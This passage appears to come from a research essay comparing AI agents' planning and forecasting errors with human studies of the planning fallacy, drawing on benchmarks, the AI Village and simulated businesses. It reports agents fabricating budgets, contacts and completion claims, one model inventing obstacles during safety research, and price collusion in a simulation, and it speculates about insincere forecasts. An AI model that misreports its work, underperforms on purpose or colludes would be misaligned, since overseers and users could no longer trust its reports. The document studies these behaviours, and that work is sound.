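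Models also underestimated what they would need in Warehouse. Too few turns can't explain that result, because every run lasted equally long and the budget wasn't in tokens. Some of the error may therefore come from a more general optimism about plans, though this is also a conjecture.

When an agent decides for itself when to stop, its running time may be less than the task needed. If overconfidence leads it to stop before the task is complete, an accurate forecast of the time needed will look too long.

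Agents do stop with work unfinished. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's test, where agents rebuilt programs, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about half an hour, whatever the program. Claude Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes, and its programs passed more of the hidden tests. A 90-minute forecast would have been about right for Opus 5 but three times too long for Sol on the same work.

The idea that early stopping accounts for much of the overestimate is a conjecture, and there is evidence against it. When the researchers asked agents to work about 16 times longer on the same tasks, scores rose on only about a quarter of them. On the rest, either more time wouldn't have helped or the agent didn't use it well. Early stopping is also unlikely to explain the overestimate on exam questions, which are among the shortest tasks and which the agents mostly answered correctly.

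Early stopping also can't explain the errors in token forecasts. An agent that stops too soon uses fewer tokens than the task needs, which should make its forecasts look too high. The forecasts were still too low, so the agents may have underestimated the tokens needed for a complete solution by more than these tests show.

An agent can make both errors at once if it expects too few calls but too much time for each. For example, it might expect to make 20 calls of 90 seconds each, or 30 minutes of work, but make 40 calls of 15 seconds each and finish in 10 minutes. Its time forecast is then three times too long. With the same starting text and growth per call as before, 20 calls would use 580,000 input tokens and 40 calls would use 1.96 million. Actual token use is therefore 3.4 times the forecast, even though the agent allowed correctly for re-reading. Token use grows faster than the number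 of calls because the agent has the longest histories to read in the additional calls.

This account is also a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could ask an agent to forecast the number of calls, the time and the tokens for the same task, then compare the forecasts with the actual figures from the run. If the account is right, the agent will forecast too few calls and too many seconds per call.

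## Human experiments on planning and their counterparts in language models

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people underestimate how long their own projects will take. Some of these depend on things a language model may lack, such as memories of earlier projects or a wish to be finished. Agents may therefore make different errors from people, as they do when they overestimate their running time, or make the same errors for different reasons.

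### Attention to the plan instead of past cases

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students with nearly complete honours theses when they would submit them. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The students also gave a date for the case in which "everything went as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished by that date.

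Planners can finish late most of the time without being biased, because durations are skewed. If the logarithm of a job's duration follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, a planner who correctly states the most likely duration will finish within it only about 21% of the time. But such a planner should expect to be late, and the students didn't. In a second study, they gave themselves a 74% chance of finishing an academic project by the date they predicted, and 37% did. In a third, the figures were 84% and 44%. These gaps of 37 and 40 points are about as large as the one Kaddour and colleagues found when GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches.

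Kahneman and Tversky had attributed the planning fallacy to the inside view. Buehler and colleagues looked for this view directly by having students think aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of a student's remarks were about plans for the project and 3% were about problems that might come up. Only 7% were about past experience, and nearly all of those were about projects that had gone well.

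The researchers then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and varied what the students did just before forecasting when they would finish:

| Before forecasting | Forecast | Actual | Finished by forecast date | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special task | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
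| Recalled when they had finished similar assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Also described how this assignment could turn out the same way | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference to students' forecasts, even though they remembered that they typically finished only about a day before a deadline. Connecting the past to the present task removed the bias, but individual forecasts were no more accurate, because about as many were now too late as too early. The exercise also made students imagine the work going more slowly than they had planned, and Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might have produced the effect.

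A language model could share this cause. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the inside view when they forecast their own running time, by listing the steps of the work. Details of the case also strongly influence models. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a test of how models estimate probabilities, added one sentence of good or bad news to a scenario, such as whether a company's founder had experience in the industry. GPT-5.4's estimates differed by about 20 points between the good and bad versions, and Claude Sonnet's differed by 26.

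Models use a base rate when they are given one. When a scenario stated that the acceptance rate was 25%, every model estimated 25%. That task is easy because the question contains the answer, whereas a planner usually has to weigh a record of past overruns against a detailed schedule that looks achievable.

Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment comes closer to this situation, because each model had the results of its earlier contracts when it judged the next one. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, much like the students who recalled their past assignments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and became much more selective. So only some models seem to neglect past cases.

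The comparison with students has another weakness for forecasts of time. The tutorial took an hour, and the students predicted which day they would finish it. Their average error of 1.3 days must have come mainly from when they started and what else they had to do. An agent normally starts at once and has no other commitments, so it doesn't have these delays.

### Judging oneself and judging others

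Buehler and colleagues also asked whether people are as optimistic about others as about themselves. They assigned three observers to each of the 41 students who had forecast, without any special task, when they would finish the tutorial. The observers knew the student's deadline and forecast, and they also saw the student's thoughts about the tutorial, record on earlier assignments, or both.

The observers predicted that the students would take 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers overestimated by 1.7 days while the students underestimated by 1.3. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students themselves. But even observers who saw only the student's thoughts predicted 8.0 days, so the record explains only a small part of their caution. Observers were also much more likely than students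 to consider what could go wrong.

People may also explain away their own delays. In the think-aloud study, students described a time they had finished a project late and a time a friend had. Independent raters scored the causes on a seven-point scale, and rated those students gave for their own delays as more temporary than those they gave for their friends' (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to that project (4.2 against 3.6). A student who blames last month's delay on a broken printer, for example, may see no reason to allow more time this month.

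If agents were optimistic for the same reason, a separate agent judging the work should be more cautious than the agent doing it. Kaddour and colleagues' observer agents became more cautious during a run, but they were far too optimistic about finished patches, including those written by another developer's model. Human observers were too pessimistic, whereas agent observers still expected success about twice as often as it occurred, or more.

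Cho and Koshiyama tried a simpler version by changing whether a scenario was about "a person", "you" or "your friend". The two models' estimates changed by less than 2 points. This is weak evidence about self-judgement, because a model told that "you are considering" starting a business has no real plan to start one. But it suggests the models weren't raising their estimates to flatter the user.

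### Misremembered durations

In 2005, the psychologists Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed that people do consult the past when they forecast, but remember their earlier tasks as shorter than they were. If so, people should underestimate how long familiar tasks will take, but not new ones. If people instead ignored the past and relied on an optimistic plan, they should underestimate new tasks the most.

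Experiments with origami support the memory account. Students who had never made the type of paper rabbit used in the task expected three of them to take 20 minutes, but took 11. Others, who were asked for an estimate only after making three, thought they had spent 10 minutes when they had spent 13.5. Students who had already made three rabbits, unlike the beginners, slightly underestimated how long another three would take.

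If faulty memories cause the error, correcting them should reduce it. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long they had actually taken on an earlier task, either counting paper or writing an essay. The students' forecasts for the next task became more accurate.

Faulty memory can't explain everything, since the students in Buehler and colleagues' study remembered finishing close to their deadlines and still predicted they would finish early. Both accounts may be right, because people may forget how long tasks took and also disregard what they remember about when they finished. A missed deadline is easy to remember, while few people know how many minutes they spent on a task last month.

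An agent in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier runs, so it can't misremember how long they took. Like the students who were new to origami, it overestimates the time it will need. This is only an analogy, but it fits the agents' overestimates better than the planning fallacy does. An agent might also learn people's faulty memories from its training text, but that would make its forecasts too short.

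Task length doesn't explain the difference between people and agents either. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under 2 minutes and underestimate the duration of longer ones. The agents in *AgentTime* had median running times of 6 to 13 minutes, which people would tend to underestimate, but the agents typically forecast too much time.

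### The wish to finish early

People may also forecast an early finish because they want one. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, MacDonald (1995) had students solve two timed sets of anagrams and then forecast their time for a third. Some students could win money for finishing quickly and some for forecasting accurately. Others could win both prizes, and the rest could win neither.

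In the first experiment, the prize for accuracy made students' forecasts more over-optimistic, largely because they then worked more slowly. It didn't have this effect in the second experiment, where the prize for speed led students to forecast shorter times and finish sooner. The reasons students gave were closer to what MacDonald expected than their forecasts and finishing times were. Those who wanted to be accurate were more likely to average their earlier times, and those who wanted to be fast were more likely to dismiss those times and expect to improve.

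Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997) found a clearer effect among taxpayers. Those who expected a refund, and so had a reason to file early, were more over-optimistic than other taxpayers about when they would file.

It is hard to say what would count as a wish to finish early in a language model. An agent has nothing else to do once it finishes, though its training may have rewarded speed or its user may have asked for it. Such a wish should make an agent underestimate its running time, but most agents overestimate it.

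Barkan and colleagues tried the equivalent of a prize for accuracy with language models. In one experiment they told the models that failing after a positive forecast would have very bad consequences, and in another that accurate forecasts mattered more than success. The models were still overconfident. This suggests that their overconfidence didn't come from a lack of incentive to be accurate, although a sentence in a prompt may be a much weaker incentive for a model than money is for a student.

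### Overlooked parts of a task

A forecast will also be too short if the planner forgets some of the work. In 2004, the psychologists Kruger and Evans reported that people gave longer and less biased estimates for a task, such as formatting a document, if they first listed its parts. The effect was larger for complicated tasks, which have more parts to overlook.

Listing the parts of a task doesn't always improve time estimates. MacDonald describes an experiment in which the psychologist Byram asked people how long it would take to build a computer stand. Estimating the time for each component first made no significant difference to the total, and neither did listing possible surprises. Someone who has the assembly instructions may already know all the steps, in which case the error must be in the time allowed for each step, or for mistakes that no list of steps includes.

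Agents seem closer to this second case. Bai and colleagues' agents had to estimate how many tokens each phase of a repair would use and still forecast too few, so they must have underestimated the work within each phase. Dividing a task into parts, which some trainers recommend to people, can't correct that kind of error.

### Honest error or deliberate understatement

Large construction projects show the same pattern. Buehler and colleagues give the example of the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open early in 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. The dispute over whether such forecasts are mistakes or lies is decades old.

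In 2002, Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported that 258 transport projects had cost an average of 28% more than forecast, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from so many overruns, and concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg's later work with Garbuio and Lovallo treated both delusion and deception as possible causes.

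Buehler and colleagues' experiments weaken the argument from failure to learn. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected, yet students kept making optimistic forecasts when they had nothing to gain from them. In one study, the researchers told half of the participants that their forecasts would be checked for accuracy, and this half was just as over-optimistic as the rest. People can therefore fail to learn for decades without lying, although this doesn't show that the promoters of railways and bridges were honest.

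Others doubt that the planning fallacy is as universal as both sides assume. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, compares two sets of projects and finds little or no planning fallacy in the cost or duration of the second set, where delays were small and hardly varied with project size. The paper also finds that how a client selects contractors affects project outcomes. This suggests that the winner's curse among bidders can cause overruns without delusion or deception.

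Researchers can test whether low forecasts are honest errors more directly with agents than with people, because they can repeat an agent's forecast with different stakes. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models staked money roughly in line with the probabilities they stated, which suggests honest error. But those models had no client to win over. An agent rewarded in training for getting jobs approved might learn to forecast low to win approval, as a promoter might, even if it behaved well in the contract experiment.

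### Asking about success and asking about failure

Most tests of optimism need to know how things turned out. Cho and Koshiyama avoided this by asking each model two questions about the same scenario, such as how likely a student is to pass an exam and how likely the student is not to pass. The two answers should add up to 100%. The researchers compare the stated chance of success with the chance of success implied by the answer about failure:

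skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives a 60% chance of passing and a 50% chance of not passing, its skew is 60 − 50 = +10. The researchers call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. They averaged the skew over 60 scenarios for each of 16 models from eight developers. Fourteen models had a positive average, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism bias lowered its estimates only slightly.

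The skew measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that gives every business a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure has a skew of zero, no matter how many of those businesses fail.

A more serious problem with calling the skew optimism is that the formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure trade places. A model that gives a 30% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure has a skew of +10, the same as the model in the exam example, although its forecast is much more pessimistic. In Cho and Koshiyama's introductory example, a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its skew is −15, so it would count as pessimistic.

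A positive skew means that a model raises its estimate of whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini is a clear case. It gave average chances of about 57% for the good outcomes and 56% for the bad ones, which the researchers describe as joint inflation, not directional optimism. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 43% for the good outcomes and 49% for the bad ones. That leans towards pessimism, but we can't say whether it is too pessimistic without knowing how the scenarios would turn out.

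This matters for tests of agents, which usually ask about success. GPT-5.4 has a skew of +10. If it inflates its estimates of success and failure equally, asking only about success gives a forecast 5 points higher than the two estimates together justify. Asking about failure as well would be an easy way to remove this effect, but the effect is much too small to explain overconfidence of 40 points.

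Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of models before and after post-training is more informative about causes. They tested 11 pairs, each consisting of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and the chat model made from it. All five Qwen models moved down and all four Llama models moved up. These are two pairs from each family:

| | Skew of base model | Skew of chat model |
|---|---|---|
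| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |

Post-training made Qwen3-14B almost perfectly consistent and made Llama-3.1-8B inconsistent. The researchers suggest this may be because Qwen's developer put more weight on rewarding truthfulness and Llama's on rewarding helpfulness, but they haven't tested this explanation. The results for base models are also rough. The researchers could read only about 60% of the answers from the base versions of the two larger Llama models.

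Six of the base models had a positive skew and five a negative one, which suggests that models did not simply pick up this habit from human writing. If they had, the base models should show it most clearly. Language also made little difference, as the skew varied almost five times as much between models as between languages for the same model. How a model states probabilities therefore depends heavily on its post-training, for which people have no close equivalent.

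### Confidence in people and in models

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked people and models the same yes-or-no questions and had them state how likely each of their answers was to be right. An algorithm generated the questions, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. People expected to get 70% right and got 66%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people but far more overconfident. Of the five models, OpenAI's o1 overestimated its chance of being right the least, by 20%, and GPT-3.5 the most, by 60%.

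People and models were similarly overconfident when they were certain. People were right on 81% of the answers they were 100% sure of, and the three best models were right on 80% to 86%. For each 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while GPT-4o's and o1's fell by about 25. At that rate, a model that is right 85% of the time when it states 100% confidence would be right only about 60% of the time when it states 90%.

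Sun and colleagues believe that models have little sense of the limits of their knowledge. A person may notice that a question concerns a Roman emperor and realize that she knows little about Rome, but a model has no information about what its training left out. A more favourable interpretation of the steep slope is that models do distinguish good answers from bad ones but squeeze the difference into a narrow range of stated confidence near 100%. A small drop in that confidence is a strong sign that the answer is wrong, so a user who knew this could read 90% as 60%. The same correction would be wrong for people, whose confidence varies more than their accuracy does.

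People and models were also unsure about different questions. The correlation between their average confidence on each question was only 0.08. If the models had learned to imitate human confidence, they should have been less sure about the questions people were unsure about.

Two other comparisons from 2025 found further differences between people and models. In Cash and colleagues' study, models judged their own answers about as well as people did. However, people lowered their confidence after doing badly, while some models often failed to. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* found that models' confidence depended less on task difficulty than people's does. When the researchers told a model to answer as an expert or a layman, its confidence changed to suit the role, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

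All of these models are old by current standards, and answering a question is much easier than carrying out a plan. However, Sun and colleagues' second experiment shows that a model's overconfidence can affect its users. Participants who saw a model's answer and could revise their own became more accurate, by 5.6 to 7 points. They also became more overconfident, by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence. An agent's forecast may likewise make its user too sure of a plan.

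### Persisting with a failing project

A planner who was too optimistic must eventually decide whether to continue. People often put more money into a failing project because of what they have already spent, especially if they made the original decision. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment on it to test a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

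The model played a financial executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions of a company and later has $20 million more to divide between them. In the original experiment, people gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The model did the reverse, giving its chosen division an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. In 500 trials with bad results, it never gave that division more than $8 million. When a predecessor had made the first investment, the model gave the failing division slightly more, $5.2 million.

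In a second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first investment. It never supported putting more money into a failing division, but it supported putting more into a successful one in only 5.6% of trials. It may have tended to reject the executive's plans however the division was performing, so this result is weak evidence about how it treats past spending.

Its behaviour changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when the copies were equals. The first study reported average amounts rather than shares of trials, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The change is still very large, since the model on its own never gave even half of the money to a failing division it had chosen.

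One possible cause is that the copies tend to agree with each other, so neither challenges the first proposal. If this tendency, rather than attachment to money already spent, is the cause, two copies should be just as ready to agree to abandon a successful division when one of them suggests it.

In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. This result doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because an executive in that position might do the same out of self-interest even if the company had never invested in the division before.

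Role-play is a problem for all four studies. The model hadn't invested any money and couldn't lose a job, so its answers may show how it thinks an executive in that position would behave. In the last study, a model that played the role well would favour the declining division. In the first study, the prompts told the model to base its decision on future earnings, which is the advice textbooks give against escalation. The scenario, with investments set in 1967 and 1972, is also well known, and o4-mini may have known from its training what the experiment was about.

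Role-play can still show what a model will do when a user gives it a similar role, which matters because some companies give agents job titles and colleagues. But it can't show whether an agent persists with its own failing work. To test that, researchers could let a coding agent get halfway through an unpromising repair and then offer it a fresh start, telling some agents that the half-finished repair is their own and others that it is a colleague's. The agent would have actually spent tokens and edited files on the repair, instead of playing a character who had invested in it.

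### Whether human remedies carry over

Errors of the same size can have different causes and need different remedies. The students in Buehler and colleagues' experiments already knew that they usually finished close to the deadline, so reminding them of this helped only when they also worked out how the same thing could happen again. An agent in a new session may have no record of its past tasks, in which case supplying that record could be enough.

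When people plan, asking someone else is a good way to avoid optimism, because an observer thinks about obstacles that the planner leaves out. But a second session of the same model may miss the same obstacles as the first and be just as optimistic.

Researchers could find out which cause applies by repeating the tutorial experiment with agents. Some agents would forecast without a record of past runs, some would see the record, and some would see it and also have to describe how the current task could turn out as the past runs did. If seeing the record was enough to correct the forecasts, the agents had lacked information. If the forecasts were corrected only when agents also wrote the description, they had neglected the record, as the students did. If neither helped, the more likely cause would be a habit of stating high numbers, learned in post-training, and the developer would have to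 change the training.

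## Observations of agents at work

An agent that runs a shop or organizes an event sets prices, promises delivery dates and chooses targets without a researcher asking for a forecast. Comparing those plans with the results can show that planning errors occur outside tests and what their consequences are. It can't show how common the errors are, because people are more likely to publish a striking failure than a plan that worked. It also rarely shows the cause, since nobody can rerun the same weeks with one thing changed. A plan may fail because the forecast was biased, but also because the agent lacked skill, lost track of events, or acted on a false report, or because a colleague did.

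### Promises in a real shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and took orders over Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), when asked for new products, it quoted a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time.

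This looks more like the human planning fallacy than anything in the controlled tests of running time does. The two are consistent, because a delivery depends on suppliers and the people who stock the shelves, while running time depends mostly on the agent.

In a second phase with newer models, Anthropic told the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering. The agent then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic. Part of the original problem was therefore that the agent hadn't looked anything up. Anthropic found that the agent had also priced metal cubes without research, some of them below cost.

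The agent skipped the research, which explains why its quotes were wrong but not why they favoured the customer. Anthropic suspects that many of the agent's problems came from its training to be helpful, which may have led it to quote the low prices and short waits that customers like to hear. The checks may not account for all of the improvement, because the model and its tools also changed.

Claudius also failed to keep to a plan, though this case involved no wrong forecast. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius said it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have lost track of its decision, since it had to rely on notes for anything too old to fit in its context, or it may have given in to the next customer who asked.

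For the second phase, Anthropic added another agent as chief executive. In one message, this agent set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, when the shop had taken $2,649.20. It gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. At that day's revenue of $408.75, closing the gap would have taken 30 more days. Without the date of the message and the final revenue, we can't tell whether the target was realistic. The target was also meant to put pressure on Claudius, so it may not have been what the chief executive expected.

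In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast the shop would be profitable in three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A trade article, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, put the shop's revenue to date at $2,000. The forecast looks optimistic, though early sales are a poor guide to sales in the third month.

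### Plans in the AI Village

In the AI Village, run by the organization Sage, agents from several developers each have a computer and internet access, and they coordinate in a group chat. Sage gives them a new goal every one to four weeks. These are the goals with a recorded plan or target:

| Goal | Plan or target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrate a story in person, May to June 2025 | 100 people | 23 people |
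| Run an experiment on people, September 2025 | 126 participants | 39 participants, with no experimental condition |
| Forecast the effects of AI, December 2025 | A shared spreadsheet of forecasts | Most agents couldn't use it |
| Build an online museum, late 2025 | 50 exhibits | At least 52, many of them behind a login |
| Raise money for charity, 2026 | More than $2,000 | $510 |

The agents missed their three targets for people and money by factors of roughly three to four, but these targets were not forecasts. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, published by Sage, explains that the agents took the target of 100 guests from a suggestion on Twitter. On the day of the event, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that 21 guests would attend, and 23 came.

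Most of the wasted effort on the event came from false reports. OpenAI's o3 invented a budget, and the agents looked for paid venues until one quoted $7,500. It then invented a list of 93 contacts, which the other agents recorded in their memories as real. All four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Meanwhile, they overlooked real progress. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a machine-written record that may contain errors, notes that the agents believed nobody had signed up two days before the event. Claude Opus 4 then opened the form and found eight names.

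The experiment on people is better evidence of overambitious planning. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, another machine-written record, describes a design with 18 conditions and five scenarios, for a total of 90 variations. Claude Opus 4.1 did a statistical calculation and concluded that the experiment needed 126 participants, seven per condition. Claude Sonnet 3.7 planned sessions in rooms that didn't exist. The agents had no money to pay participants and no way to meet them. After four days, Sage's staff told the agents to plan something they could carry out.

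The target of 126 participants was the number needed for the statistics, not a forecast of how many the agents would recruit, so the shortfall of 87 doesn't measure their optimism. They erred by adopting the design without checking whether they could carry it out. Tekofsky suggests in *Research Robots* that this may be partly because the researchers described in training data have different abilities from the agents, especially physical ones. A similar explanation might apply to agents that base time forecasts on how long people take.

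Other problems would have ruined a modest plan too. The agents lacked the skill to pass the tests that websites use to keep out automated visitors. They also lost track of their own design. The survey asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year, which was supposed to determine the participant's condition. But the agents never built the step that assigned people to conditions, so the experiment would have failed even with all 126 participants.

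The December 2025 plan failed for similar reasons. AI Digest's *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* records that GPT-5 spent 79 minutes on a single invisible character in the code for the shared spreadsheet. GPT-5.1 reported that its check of the spreadsheet had fully succeeded, but four other agents couldn't open it. Several agents rushed because they thought the deadline was noon, when it was 2 p.m. Six agents still published their forecasts separately.

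Agents can also exceed a target, as they did with the museum. AI Digest attributes this to repeated checking. However, the agents couldn't reliably make the exhibits public.

In the 2026 fundraiser, the agents began with the wrong record to beat because they had read on one agent's page that the previous year's campaign raised $232. They discovered during the campaign that the real total was about $1,984. Past results help a planner only if they are accurate. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) gives several reasons for the lower total in 2026: fewer people followed the campaign, people could no longer help in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty. These changes happened together, so the two totals can't show whether the newer agents planned better or worse.

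In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the project an existence proof rather than a controlled experiment. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, and one agent's false claim can mislead the others. She reviewed 16 goals and 19 models and found that the later models stayed on task longer and were more truthful. Unlike o3, for example, GPT-5.2 had not made up a budget or a phone.

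### Simulated businesses

Vending-Bench and YC-Bench are simulations with no real customers or money. Researchers can run them several times and inspect every decision, which makes it easier to find out why a plan failed.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. When an agent ordered goods, it received an expected delivery date. Agents often assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, but a delivery could come later in the day. When restocking failed, they tried to fix the problem, though they only needed to wait a few hours.

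In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. It ended that run with $476, compared with its average of $2,218 over five runs. The supplier's delivery forecast was wrong by hours at most. The run went badly because the model treated the forecast as a record of what had happened and didn't check the stock again later. Memory limits don't fully explain the failures, since the model stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up.

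These models are old, and newer ones do much better in later versions of the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which deliveries can be late or fail, so an agent can no longer assume that goods will arrive. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a test with competing machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This resembles Claudius's return to discounts, but it might have been deliberate, because a seller gains by undercutting rivals who keep to the agreed price.

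The best evidence of misjudged completion times comes from *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models each ran a simulated start-up for a year, starting with $200,000. The models accepted contracts with deadlines and assigned employees to them. They could look up the amount of work in a contract and how fast each employee worked, so estimating the completion time took only simple arithmetic. Even so, for 7 of 11 models, a substantial share of the failed contracts failed because the model chose employees who were too slow or spread its employees over too many contracts.

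Suppose a contract needs 800 units of work and the team completes 20 an hour, so the contract takes 40 hours. If the team divides its time equally among four such contracts, it finishes all four after 160 hours. With a deadline of 60 working hours from acceptance, it would miss all four, but it could meet every deadline by accepting the contracts one at a time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down the correct rule for checking whether a contract was feasible and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four contracts without inspecting them, and it averaged about seven at once over the whole run. Two of its three runs went bankrupt. It ended with an average of $103,000 across the three, compared with $1.27 million for Claude Opus 4.6.

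He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. Their prompt for every model included the instruction to "run multiple tasks concurrently when possible". Sonnet 4.6 may have followed that instruction instead of its own rule, although the prompt also included a warning that employees split their time between tasks. Either way, the model could estimate completion times but didn't use the estimate when it accepted work.

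About a third of the clients were adversarial, meaning that their contracts at least tripled in size after the model accepted them. A model couldn't be expected to foresee its first missed deadline with such a client. But models could look up how often they had failed with each client, and half of the models still accepted adversarial clients' contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. In two-thirds of runs, the models never wrote a note about avoiding particular clients. They resembled the students who remembered their late assignments but didn't use them to forecast the next one.

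An accurate forecast also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Grok 4.20 correctly noted that it had enough money left for a month. With six days left, it took a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulated a software company over 500 days. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses and cash. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished above the starting balance of $1 million, and a fixed-rule program did better than every model. Forecasting in detail clearly wasn't enough to ensure good results, but final cash can't show whether the agents' forecasts were too optimistic or their decisions were poor.

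### Schedules for coding work

Developers who ask a coding agent for a plan often find that it overestimates how long the work will take, whereas Claudius's delivery times were optimistic. Eivind Kjosbakken reported in August 2026 that Claude had estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took one day. In May 2026, Clinton Stark described a phase of work that Claude expected to take 6 to 8 hours but finished in about 10 minutes, which made the estimate 36 to 48 times the actual time.

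These errors are far larger than the average overestimates of 1.3 to 3 times in *AgentTime*. The wording of the question may explain much of the difference. *AgentTime* asked how long the task would take "you", but a request for a plan often doesn't specify who will do the work. An agent may answer with a schedule for human programmers, which could be reasonable for them. Two published anecdotes also can't show what a typical estimate looks like, because people are unlikely to write an article about a schedule that was roughly right.

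A schedule like this can still affect what the agent does. If the agent expects the next phase to take two weeks, it may stop and ask for permission, although the work would take minutes. It may also choose a quick patch because it expects a proper repair would take too long. The user then loses time or gets worse software, and may never learn that the estimate was wrong.

### Estimates that may not be sincere

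Agents' reports of their own work are sometimes false. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Tekofsky's review of 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did so. The review could only find intentions that appeared in the summaries, so the other false claims were not necessarily honest mistakes.

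Forecasts may also be insincere. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra invent obstacles during safety research. An agent that does this could also exaggerate how long a task will take, to avoid doing it, whereas promoters of human projects may understate costs to win approval. An observer who sees only the estimate and the actual time could not tell the agent's exaggeration from an honest overestimate.

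## Trials of rationality training on people

Lessons about errors of judgement, and practice in avoiding them, reduce those errors on tests, but usually only a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Its main estimate, based on 160 results from 41 of the trials, is that trained students did better than untrained ones by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a normal curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of the untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

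The effect of training depends on the bias. Students found it hard to overcome the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, hardly changed, according to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the reviewers' own account of their work. Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback.

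The same account ranks games above lectures, and the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) reports that training on a range of biases helped most. The published abstract is worded more cautiously and calls for more research into which teaching methods work best.

Even the estimate of 0.26 may be too high. All of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their design or reporting could have distorted the results, and some trials with disappointing results may never have been published. The improvement was also on the tasks that the training targeted, and Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether students make better decisions outside the classroom.

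### A game or a video

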